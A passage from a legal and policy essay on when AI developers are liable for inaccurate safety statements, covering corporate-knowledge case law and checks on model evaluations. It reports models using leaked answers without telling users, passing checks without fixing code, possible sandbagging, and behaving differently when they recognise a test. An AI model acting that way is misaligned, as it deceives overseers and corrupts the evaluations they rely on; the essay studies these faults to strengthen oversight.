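Later courts have mostly confined the decision to knowledge of facts and have refused to combine several employees' innocent states of mind into a guilty intention. *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc.* (2010), decided by the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, shows why. Julia McCauley, a nursing-home resident with dementia, was supposed to wear a bracelet that set off an alarm and locked the front doors if she came near them. An administrative employee, asked to clean up the residents' treatment sheets, misunderstood and deleted the bracelet orders. The nurses' monthly checks missed the deletion. Months later, the nurse on duty was a substitute who did not know McCauley and who looked for a bracelet only if the sheet called for one. McCauley left in her wheelchair without a bracelet, fell down eight steps and died.

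Prosecutors wanted to prove manslaughter by combining the deletion, the missed checks and what McCauley's regular nurses knew. The court refused, because manslaughter requires recklessness and the negligence of several people cannot be combined into recklessness by their employer. But it accepted that in civil cases a company can be treated as knowing facts that no single employee knew. A caveat could disappear from a safety report much as the bracelet order did, if someone shortened a results table and every later reviewer checked only the table.

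In a civil case against the contractor SAIC, the D.C. Circuit (2010) would not combine even the knowledge of different employees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired SAIC to advise on recycling radioactively contaminated materials. SAIC certified that it had no conflicts of interest, but it was also working for companies with a stake in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which requires proof that a company acted knowingly, meaning with actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth.

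The trial judge had told jurors to combine what all of SAIC's employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The jury found for the government, and trebled damages and penalties brought the award to about $6.5 million. The appeals court vacated the award, objecting that the pool could make SAIC liable even if nobody had connected the contracts and the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. Such liability would punish "negligence or mistake by another name", which Congress had not intended.

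A developer could not defend itself by arguing that combining employees' knowledge would punish carelessness, because California, New York and Illinois do penalise careless safety statements. But it could cite the D.C. Circuit's concern for a company that took reasonable steps, which fits the exception in those laws well.

Criminal prosecutors have had little success in going further. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) describes the prosecution of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric over pipeline safety. In 2015 a federal court in California let the indictment stand, although the prosecutor had told the grand jury it could charge the company based on all its employees' actions. But the judge later told the trial jury that the company had acted wilfully only if an individual employee had. In December 2025, senior Justice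 Department officials said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they could also charge an individual. That policy does not bind a state Attorney General bringing a civil claim under an AI law.

### Whose mind counts in securities fraud?

Investors who sue for securities fraud must prove scienter, so their cases raise the same problem about published statements. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), the federal appeals court that covers Texas considered only what was known by the people who made or approved the statement, or supplied information or wording for it. In the outage example, those people would include the evaluator, because the sentence rests on her study, but not the engineer. Since the evaluator did not know about the outage, the company would have no scienter.

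Judge Richard Posner explained the reasoning in *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), decided by the appeals court in Chicago. A junior employee may make a mistake that an executive then repeats to the public. If the executive did nothing worse than fail to catch the mistake, nobody has committed fraud, even though the statement was false.

Posner accepted that some falsehoods are too large to be mistakes. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year and the true number was zero, a court could infer that someone senior knew, even if investors could not yet say who. In *Teamsters v. Dynex* (2008), the appeals court that covers New York also accepted that investors could sometimes allege a company's scienter without identifying a guilty individual, but it found that the investors in that case had not alleged enough.

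This inference is easy to confuse with combined knowledge. Posner's example assumes that someone was dishonest and that investors don't yet know who, whereas no one in the outage example was dishonest. An AI company would come closer to Posner's example if it announced the results of a biological-weapons study it had never carried out.

*In re Omnicare* (2014), a separate lawsuit from the one that produced the Supreme Court's ruling on opinions, gives the most detailed list of people whose state of mind counts. The appeals court that covers Ohio included anyone who prepared, reviewed or approved the statement or supplied information for it. It also included directors and senior managers who tolerated or recklessly disregarded the falsehood after publication. The shareholders lost even under this wider test. For an AI developer, the inclusion of directors and senior managers matters most when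 a system card stays online after the company's executives have learned that a central result was wrong.

### The surgical gowns in Jackson v. Abernathy

The Second Circuit's *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020) is the closest of the fraud cases to an AI safety dispute, because it concerned claims that depended on tests of a product meant to protect people from a deadly hazard. Kimberly-Clark and its former subsidiary Halyard Health, later renamed Avanos, sold MicroCool surgical gowns as meeting the highest level of an industry standard. That level requires a gown to keep out blood-borne pathogens in every critical zone, including the sleeves. An investor, Ronald Jackson, alleged that senior executives had told shareholders the gowns met the standards while knowing the gowns had problems.

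The trial court dismissed Jackson's complaint because he had not adequately alleged that the executives knew. He then tried to add evidence from a separate consumer case in California, where three employees had testified that the gowns' compliance problems "were well known at the companies". *Second Circuit Opinion on Corporate Scienter in Securities Fraud Class Actions* (Hou, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) explains that one of them was president of Kimberly-Clark's healthcare division and reported directly to the chief executive. The other two were its director of global strategic marketing and its global director of surgical and infection prevention. The California jury had found that the companies intentionally misled consumers. On appeal, Jackson dropped his claims against individual executives and argued that the testimony was enough to show the companies' scienter.

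The Second Circuit disagreed. The three employees had raised concerns about the failed tests, which suggested that they did not intend to deceive anyone. Jackson's allegation that they had warned "unidentified senior executives" was too vague. He had also supplied no "connective tissue" between the employees and the statements to investors, so the judges could only guess whether any of the three had helped to write or review those statements. The court also would not assume that senior executives must have known about the gown's faults just because it was a key product.

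A tester who objects to a false claim shows that she is honest, so investors can't use her state of mind to attribute a guilty mind to the company. Her objection helps them only if they can show who received it and what that person then did about the claim. In a dispute over a system card, the record of who opened a tester's warning could therefore matter as much as the warning.

The Second Circuit also gave no weight to the California verdict. It doubted that the same people's state of mind mattered for both consumer fraud and securities fraud. A state Attorney General could use that remark to argue that *Jackson* does not control a law about safety statements to the public. The verdict itself is weak support, though. According to Proskauer's *Split Ninth Circuit Panel Vacates $24M Judgment*, the jury awarded $450 million, the trial court reduced this to $24 million, and an appeals court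 vacated the judgment after finding that the class representative lacked standing to sue Halyard.

Both companies later made admissions to federal prosecutors. The Justice Department's *Avanos Medical Inc. to Pay $22 Million to Resolve Criminal Charge* (2021) reports that Avanos admitted selling hundreds of thousands of mislabelled gowns. In November 2014, it had also sent hospitals letters assuring them that the gowns met the revised standard, though its employees knew they never had. At least one letter was a reply to a healthcare provider that wanted gowns for the Ebola outbreak. According to the Justice Department's *Kimberly-Clark Corporation to Pay Up to $40M to Resolve Criminal Charge*, Kimberly-Clark admitted in 2025 that an employee had directed others to prepare test samples that did not meet the testing requirements. The company did this to avoid a filing with the Food and Drug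 Administration (FDA).

These admissions concern customers and the FDA, so they do not prove that executives deceived shareholders. But the Second Circuit ruled only on what Jackson was able to allege and never decided what the companies knew. Private investors have to allege detailed facts before they can demand a company's documents. An Attorney General can usually demand documents before suing, and so has a better chance of finding the connection that Jackson could not.

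To fix the problem, Avanos made its quality and regulatory departments report directly to the chief executive and revised its procedures for approving marketing material. These changes put the people with the test results in closer contact with the people making the claims.

### Australia and the company's systems

Australian courts have been more willing to combine what different people know about the same transaction. In *Krakowski v Eurolynx* (1995), a couple bought leased commercial premises without knowing that the seller had given the tenant financial incentives to take the lease, so the lease made the property look more valuable than it was. The High Court of Australia held the seller liable for fraud. It said that dividing one transaction among several officers does not relieve a company of responsibility based on what each of them knows.

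*Commonwealth Bank v Kojic* (2016) set a limit on combining what different officers of a company know. The trial judge had added together what two bank officers knew and found that the bank had acted unconscionably towards two customers, although neither officer had. Three Federal Court judges reversed the decision. They found it hard to see how a company could behave unconscionably through people who had all behaved properly. Combining knowledge is easier to justify where one officer had a duty to tell the other. The engineer and the evaluator in the outage example might meet that condition if the engineer's job included telling evaluators about faults in their tools.

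Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argues that a company's intentions lie in the systems, policies and practices by which it operates. She calls this theory systems intentionality. On this theory, a court can work out what the company intended without finding a guilty individual, by looking at what its system was set up to do and what the company kept doing once the results were visible.

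The High Court of Australia considered a system of this kind in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). A vocational college whose students paid with government loans had two safeguards against unsuitable enrolments: it called students whom its agents had recruited, and it withdrew inactive students before they became liable for the fees. The college removed both safeguards, and many people were left with debts for courses they never really took. The High Court upheld the finding that the college had acted unconscionably, and members of the court drew on Bant's work.

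Suppose an AI company's software sends every reassuring result to the team that writes its system cards and leaves every alarming one in a channel that only engineers read. Each employee may be honest, but on Bant's theory the company may still be dishonest, especially if it has used the arrangement for several releases and seen the resulting system cards. The jury instruction on organisational indifference in *Bank of New England* expressed a similar idea.

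The theory's weakness is that many bad systems are accidents. The alarming results may have reached only the engineers because someone set up a mailing list hastily three years earlier. A court that inferred an intention to mislead from the mailing list alone would be mistaking disorganization for dishonesty. The inference is much stronger if managers knew about the gap and left it open, as the college's managers did when they removed the safeguards.

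### Wilful blindness

A person who deliberately avoids learning a fact can be treated as knowing it. The US Supreme Court set out a two-part test for this in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must have believed that the fact was very likely true and must have taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. In that case, a company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court found this enough to treat the company as knowing that it was infringing a patent.

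An executive probably meets both parts if she suspects that the search tool failed and tells the evaluators not to send her the logs until after the launch. She does not meet them if the possibility never occurred to her, even if any careful person would have thought of it. In that case she has been negligent, but a fraud claim against her would probably fail.

Companies can also organise themselves so that they don't learn their statements are false. The D.C. Circuit refused to treat what different employees knew as the company's collective knowledge, but it added that if a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, this could help to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. Congress included those terms in the False Claims Act partly to cover executives who insulate themselves from what their subordinates know. Nyquist and colleagues therefore warn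 companies not to appear to take advantage of a lack of information sharing between departments.

AI companies have legitimate reasons to limit who can see some results. A full account of how a model helped novices with a pathogen could be dangerous, for example, and a company may sensibly restrict it to a few biologists. Before the company publishes a conclusion, one of those biologists can still read the draft and say whether the restricted results support it, without showing those results to anyone else.

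### Why a reasonableness standard changes the result

Every American fraud case discussed here suggests that the company in the outage example is innocent. Nobody intended to mislead or suspected a fault, and no one person knew both relevant facts. The company would probably also satisfy the good-faith half of the exception in the state AI laws, unless the court adopted the instruction from *Bank of New England*.

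The company recorded when the tool was down and when each session took place, and comparing the two records would have taken a few minutes. If nobody had the job of comparing them, and there was no way for news of the outage to reach the author, the statement was probably unreasonable. The absence of a guilty individual does not help the company, because on Lord Diplock's view in *Tesco v Nattrass* it points to a defective system.

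Combined knowledge also affects the developers' argument that a statement is reasonable if it fairly reflects the evidence in hand, because that test depends on whose evidence counts. If only the author's evidence counted, a company could make its statements more reasonable by telling the author less. A court would do better to count the evidence held by everyone whose work went into the study, including the people who kept its tools running. That is close to the "collective pool" the D.C. Circuit rejected, but its purpose here is to identify what a careful company could have brought together. The court must still ask whether this company should have done so.

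A developer often should not be faulted when no single person knew that its statement was wrong. Suppose an employee in another department tried some biology questions on the model over a weekend, got a worrying answer, and mentioned it only to a friend. The company literally possessed that information, but no sensible procedure would have brought it to the statement's author before publication. The same is true of two harmless-looking facts that seem connected only after an accident.

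So under the state AI laws, liability will seldom depend on whether the company collectively "knew" the statement was wrong. Collective knowledge could still affect the size of the penalty, and it remains central if investors sue for fraud over the same statement.

### Evidence that only an AI system has read

An AI agent might run 40,000 trials of a new model overnight, sort the transcripts and give the evaluators a one-page summary. Its working notes might record that the search tool failed in 8,000 of the trials, but the summary leaves this out and nobody opens the notes. No court is known to have decided whether the company in that situation knows what the notes contain, so any answer has to extrapolate from cases about simpler software.

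If a junior evaluator had written the notes, American agency law would probably treat the company as knowing about the failures. But an AI agent is not an employee in that sense. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group of judges and lawyers, takes the view in its 2026 statement on liability for AI harms that AI has no legal personality in English law and so cannot itself be liable. It would be odd for something that is not a person to have knowledge that the law could attribute to the company.

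In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted when software had made trades with no one watching. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, a program run by the trading firm B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that B2C2 had known the other side was making a mistake. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades. He had not known that anyone would trade at those prices by mistake, and Quoine lost.

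Under the majority's approach, a court would ask what the evaluators who set up the AI agent knew, and they knew nothing about the failures. The comparison is imperfect because the judges stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic and did only what its programmer had told it to do, whereas people who ask an AI agent to review transcripts cannot predict what it will find. Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. His approach seems to suit the unread notes better, since a careful evaluator who read them would have stopped the report.

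A simpler approach is to treat the notes as company records, which avoids any debate about what an AI system knows. Under what lawyers call constructive knowledge, a company is treated as knowing what reasonable inquiry would have revealed. In *BarChris*, for example, the lawyer Grant lost his defence partly because of meeting notes he had never asked to see.

How much inquiry is reasonable would depend on the notes. If a line at the top of a file records 8,000 tool failures, a company has little excuse for missing it. It has a better excuse if the failures were visible only to someone who compared timestamps across thousands of transcripts. But AI makes that comparison cheap. The crisp maker Golden Wonder could not afford to weigh every bag, whereas a developer can usually afford to have software search every transcript for error messages. As the cost of checking falls, courts may expect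 developers to check more.

Managers might also instruct the agent to leave tool failures out of its summaries because reports of failures had delayed earlier launches. If the managers thought failures were likely, that would begin to look like wilful blindness. The instruction would be unusually good evidence, since it would show in writing what they had chosen not to be told.

### Statements that AI drafts

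*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision on a company's responsibility for what its AI system wrote. An Air Canada chatbot told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Another page of the airline's website stated the opposite. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

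A Canadian small-claims ruling does not bind American courts, but a developer making the same argument about a system card would be unlikely to do better. Because the claim was for negligence, the tribunal did not need to decide what the chatbot knew or whether anyone at Air Canada meant to mislead. The reasonableness condition in the state AI laws would also let a court leave those questions undecided.

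Good faith is harder to assess. If a head of safety reads an AI-drafted report, checks it and believes it, her belief counts just as it would if a junior colleague had written the draft. If the company publishes the report automatically and nobody reads it, no one has an honest belief in its contents. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a false statement can be fraudulent if the speaker makes it without believing it is true, even if the speaker doesn't know it is false. On that reasoning, a developer that publishes a safety claim no human has considered might fail the good-faith condition even though nobody lied. No court is known to have gone that far, and a developer could reply that it honestly trusted a drafting system with a good record.

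That reply would be weaker for a company that, like Anthropic, has warned investors that misbehaviour by its own models could undermine its safety research. If a model drafts its own safety report, or its successor's, the company clearly should check the draft against the original results.

An AI drafting system can also bring together facts that no employee has connected. Its source files might include both the outage record and the session times when it writes that the model gave novices no meaningful help. On the taskforce's view of legal personality, the fact that the software had processed both files would not by itself mean that the company knew the study had failed. But the company could no longer say that the facts were scattered across it. The Attorney General could rebut that claim with only the list of files the system had used, and could ask why nobody had told the system to look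 for contradictions.

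## What checks should an evaluation pass before a developer relies on it?

An evaluation can support a false safety statement even if every tool works. Testers may fail to elicit the model's full capabilities, run too few trials, grade the answers wrongly, leave the solutions where the model can find them, or test a version the developer never releases. The model may behave differently because the task looks like a test. Whoever writes the summary may claim more than the data support. Each of these faults has a check, and each check leaves a record the developer could later show a court.

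| Fault | Check | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | A protocol fixed in advance | The dated protocol and a log of every setting tried |
| Too few trials | Error bars that allow for repeated tasks | The number of tasks and trials, and the calculation |
| Wrong grades | An audit in which experts re-grade a random sample | Both sets of grades and how often they agree |
| Leaked answers | Transcript review | The suspicious transcripts and the reviewer's decision on each |
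| Wrong version | Matching the tested model to the released one | The identifier and settings of each |
| Hidden faults in the set-up | An independent re-run | The second set of results and an explanation of any gap |
| Test recognition | The same tasks in test-like and realistic settings | Results from both settings |
| Overstated summary | Comparing each sentence with the data | An evidence file linking claims to results |

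Published standards already cover many of these checks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company should report about chemical and biological tests, including the exact model version, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by NAAIMES, a network of ten governments and the bodies that test AI for them, covers how to run the tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a draft on similar practices in January 2026.

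All three are voluntary and have gaps. STREAM concerns the quality of reporting, so a company could fully satisfy it when reporting a poor test. The NAAIMES document is for outside evaluators running automated tests. It excludes studies of how much a model helps people, the kind behind the sample sentence about biological weapons, and does not cover how to interpret results.

### Elicitation

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much a score can depend on the set-up. On a test of reading specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% when it could crop the images and run code. If this had tested a dangerous skill, a company reporting only the lower score would have badly understated what a user with ordinary software could do.

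Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. A model that refuses to answer a question about a pathogen gets the same zero as one that cannot answer it, but someone may later find a way round the refusal. Anthropic therefore ran several of its weapons tests on a "helpful-only" version with the safeguards removed, and even that version occasionally refused.

Before testing starts, the protocol should specify which tools the model will have, how many attempts it gets and how hard the testers will try to improve its score. Otherwise, testers can stop while the score is still comfortably low. NAAIMES also recommends splitting the tasks into separate sets: a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Testers who use the same tasks for tuning and the final score may find settings that work well only on those tasks.

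The protocol should also state what each result would mean. In a test of influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its danger thresholds. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test appeared saturated, meaning it was too easy to distinguish between strong models' abilities. Those doubts are fair, and Anthropic disclosed them, but the simulated targets were part of the design from the start. If a high score on such a test proves little, the protocol should name the harder test that will follow one.

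### How many trials are enough?

Suppose testers try 300 times to get a model to help with a weapon, and its safeguards hold every time. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of the safeguards holding all 300 times is (1 − *p*)^300, which equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. This is the 95% upper bound, because if the true rate were higher, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. When there are no failures, the bound is approximately three divided by the number of trials.

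A failure rate of 1% can matter a great deal, because 100,000 such requests would produce 1,000 failures. The next table shows how easily a test can miss a true failure rate of 0.5%.

| Independent trials | Chance of seeing no failures | 95% upper bound if there are none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 3% |
| 300 | 22% | 1% |
| 600 | 5% | 0.5% |

Anthropic's card describes a check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in its automated cyberattack tests of Mythos 5.1. The company drew 300 transcripts at random from these tests, and a grading model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the grading model would have recognised sandbagging, this suggests that it affected no more than about 1% of the transcripts in that pool. Anthropic called the audit "lightweight" and reported only that it generally saw no sandbagging that would have changed the results, a claim about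 as strong as the sample can support.

The arithmetic assumes that trials are independent, and often they aren't. On a benchmark of 70 scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% over 700 trials, ten for each task. If the trials had been independent, the standard error would have been about 1.9 percentage points. Anthropic reported 3.5 to 4.5 points, because a model tends to solve a given task nearly every time or hardly ever. The 700 trials therefore gave only as much information as about 120 to 200 independent ones.

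The same problem could affect the 300 trials of the safeguards. If they consist of 30 prompts, each repeated ten times, and the model always responds to a given prompt the same way, the testers have only 30 independent results. The upper bound is then almost 10%.

Running more trials also doesn't make an unrepresentative test representative. Real attackers choose their own prompts, share methods that work and try again the next day. If one employee wrote all 300 prompts in an afternoon, the 1% bound applies only to prompts like that employee's. A random sample supports conclusions only about the pool it came from, and nobody can randomly sample the attacks that people will invent after launch.

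### Graders, leaks and transcripts

Many evaluations use a second AI model to grade the answers, and the choice of grader can affect scores more than the differences between the models being tested. When Anthropic ran a benchmark of research reports with a different grader than the benchmark's creators had used, it noted that changing the grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points while leaving the models in the same order. Such a shift might invalidate a claim that a model falls below a fixed danger threshold, even if a claim that one model outperforms another still holds.

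The questions and scoring rules can be wrong too. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problems in a physics benchmark because the problems contained typos or were ambiguous or underspecified. It also plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA that evades gene-synthesis companies' screening. The test's automatic grader may reject some approaches that would work and pass others that would not produce a functioning virus.

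In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which faulty scoring had made models look weaker than they were. A scoring bug in one set of tasks understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, and overly strict marking in another understated Claude Opus 4.5's by 17%. They also examined an airline customer service benchmark themselves and found that errors and ambiguities in its tasks had led it to underestimate leading models' reliability by nearly 50%. An audit in which experts re-grade a random sample can catch bad marking, but catching a faulty question requires reading the transcript, the full record of what the model saw and did.

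Transcripts also reveal when models find leaked answers or pass a task without properly solving it. CAISI searched the transcripts of its own tests and found that GPT-5 had looked up the solutions to three hacking challenges online, and o3, an older OpenAI model, had done so for one. In 5 of 498 programming tasks, another model, o4-mini, passed the automatic checks without properly fixing the software. CAISI had also accidentally left one solution in a configuration file, where models found it.

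Leaks raise scores, which is a problem when a high score is reassuring, as in a test of whether a model spots attacks. They can also distort comparisons between models, even in a test of dangerous abilities, where a high score makes a developer more cautious. If last year's model found the answers online and this year's could not, equal scores would hide an increase in ability.

Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the transcript. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 programming tasks with the solution left in the files, and the model used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

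### Versions and re-runs

In the opening summary of its chapter on catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote that "all the evaluations in this section were run on the final snapshot" of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explained that several scores, including some from tests relevant to biological weapons, came from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. If the first statement covered the whole chapter, as a reader could easily assume, it was wrong.

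Anthropic had a good reason to use the earlier snapshot, which refused less often, and it described that snapshot as representative of the final model. The card includes this explanation, so a court that read the card as a whole, as *Omnicare* requires for opinions in securities filings, might find that it misled nobody. Still, comparing the sentence with the test records would have revealed the discrepancy before publication. A developer can support a claim that a snapshot is representative by repeating some of the tests on the final version and publishing any differences.

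A check that the right model was tested should cover more than its name. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record the version, the company serving the model, the test software and all the settings, because the same underlying model can perform quite differently on different systems. Safeguards can also switch models during a test. In one of Anthropic's programming tests, safety filters sent at least one step to an older model in 72% of runs, although this affected under 1% of all steps.

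In an independent re-run, another team sets up the test from the written protocol and compares its results with the original ones. This can reveal set-up effects that nobody thought to look for. When Anthropic updated the software for a virology test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order although neither model had changed. Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful, but any ranking of the two models on this test would have depended partly on the software. Other re-runs give reassuringly similar results. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, Anthropic measured 52.3% for Opus 5 and the public leaderboard showed 51.8%.

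### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for signs of this in a model's internal activity and found them in about 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations.

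A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for a safety statement if it changes what the model does. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The episodes may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not prove that suspicion made the model safer. An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is better evidence of cause and effect. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested and decreased when they introduced such reasoning.

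Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example in which a model schemes against its users in 5% of test cases, and the developer claims that the rate in real use is below 10%. If recognising the test lowers the measured rate by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25% and the claim is false. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

To check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, testers can give it the same tasks in an obviously artificial setting and in one that closely resembles normal use, then compare the results. They can also search the transcripts for mentions of being tested, although NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If the developer cannot rule out an effect, it should narrow the claim, for example to "in tests that the model may have recognised as tests, it schemed in 5% of cases".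 A finding that a model *can* do something dangerous does not need this caveat, because the model demonstrated the ability during the test.

### Comparing the wording with the data

Anthropic issued corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it in June. The card had misdescribed the results in one figure, put the name "Mythos" on figures about Fable in three sections, and stated the wrong effort level for another result. These mistakes look small, and Anthropic corrected them quickly and openly, but a swapped model name in a table of weapons tests could be a material error.

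A summary can also overstate a result without getting any number wrong. Suppose a study gives 20 novices a model and another 20 only a search engine, and the researchers find no statistically significant difference. The company writes that the model gave "no meaningful help". But even if the model had tripled the true success rate, from 10% to 30%, a study this small would usually have found no significant difference. The data would support only a much weaker claim, such as "our study was too small to rule out a substantial effect".

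Someone who did not write the summary should check each sentence against the result it is based on. The sentence should not extend to a version or group of users that the result does not cover, or express more certainty than the result supports. As McCaslin and colleagues suggest, the company should also state what evidence would have disproved the conclusion and whether it decided this before testing. The evidence file should include the reviewer's notes and any resulting changes to the wording.

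### When is it negligent to skip a check?

American courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it could prevent. The best-known formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and could have called for help in time if he had been aboard. Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York reasoned that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

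Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer applies the formula to decide whether to read the logs of its biological-weapons study. Reading them costs $2,000 in staff time. There is a 2% chance that they reveal a fault that made the result worthless and, if they do, a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. If the model is dangerous and the company publishes a false reassurance, there is a 1% chance that this leads to a catastrophe costing $1 billion. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1 in 50,000, so the expected loss from skipping the logs is $20,000. That is more than the $2,000 cost of reading them, so skipping them is negligent under the formula, even if the loss estimate is five times too high.

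Repeating the whole study might cost $3 million. If the repeat had a 5% chance of revealing a fault that cheaper checks had missed, the expected loss from skipping it would be $50,000 on the same assumptions, and the developer could reasonably skip it. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, however, the expected loss would be $5 million and the repeat would be worthwhile. Nobody knows the right figures, so the formula is most useful for cheap checks, where almost any plausible figures lead to the same decision. A developer that reasonably skips an expensive check can still tell readers so at very little cost.

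A developer that skipped a cheap check might reply that its competitors skip it too. Hand had rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Neither had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed weather reports that would have persuaded them to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, because an entire industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, conclude that voluntary standards such as NIST's could carry weight in American courts even if most companies ignore them. (NIST is the US standards agency, of which CAISI is part.)

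Software that searches transcripts for cheating and broken tools looks like the radio, because it is available and costs far less than running more evaluations. Anthropic had a model review every transcript from its web-assisted runs of an academic benchmark to see whether Fable 5.1 had looked up the answers. For its sandbagging audit, Anthropic sampled 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities. The audit had a different purpose and a sample may have been enough, but a lawyer for the state would ask why Anthropic reviewed the academic benchmark more fully.

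### Is the science too immature?

Developers can fairly object that nobody has settled how to evaluate these models. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to reading transcripts, says much of its advice comes from informal experiments and anecdotal experience. A court that treated today's checklist as permanent could also force companies to keep running tests that experts no longer trust, such as the DNA-screening test that Anthropic plans to drop.

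The objection is strongest for questions that researchers cannot yet answer, such as how to measure whether a model recognizes a test when it never says so. An honest developer could choose a method that later turns out to be poor, and the words "under the circumstances" in the state AI laws should protect that developer. The objection is much weaker for simpler checks, such as comparing two version numbers, reading an error log or calculating the upper bound from 300 trials, which require no new science. Even the problem of repeated tasks has established solutions, and NIST has demonstrated one using results from 22 leading models.

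A court could therefore require a developer to have a sensible answer to each known fault without dictating the method. Because the science is immature, the developer also has reason to claim less when nobody knows whether a test can detect the danger.

Some evaluators have already declined to draw conclusions because a model seemed to recognise the tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that would not issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested. In a passage of the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of tests for blackmail and other extreme behaviour. It explained that the model had shown many clear signs of recognising the scenarios, and that it did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in similar real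 situations.

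## How far may a developer rely on outside evaluators and auditors?

If an outside evaluator declines to give an opinion, the developer has nothing to quote. Usually, though, the evaluator reaches a conclusion, and the developer can tell the public that independent experts agree with it. How much their agreement helps depends on what the experts did, because "independent assessment" can mean any of three services.

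In an outside test, the evaluator runs its own tasks on the model. A reviewer of a risk report reads the developer's argument that the danger is low and judges whether the evidence supports it. An auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require, and whether its internal controls work. (An internal control is a routine safeguard against error, such as a rule that someone must read the test logs before publication.)

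| Service | What it can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Outside test | What one version of the model did on the evaluator's tasks | How the company uses the model internally, or how staff would handle a problem |
| Review of a risk report | That the conclusion follows from the evidence the reviewer saw | That the reviewer saw everything important |
| Audit | That staff followed the law and the company's procedures in the period audited | That the procedures are strict enough, or that the model is safe |

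If outsiders checked the sample sentence about biological weapons, a tester could repeat the novice study, a reviewer could object that half an hour was too short, and an auditor could discover that nobody had read the logs. Each could do a good job and still miss what the others would find.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems, ran a quick outside test of Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. It could not set one, because Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and added that a more confident answer would require more time, tests and information from Anthropic. A developer could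 cite this test as evidence that the model probably cannot automate such projects, but not to claim that it definitely cannot.

More tasks would not have fixed everything. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, and that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model.

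### METR's October review

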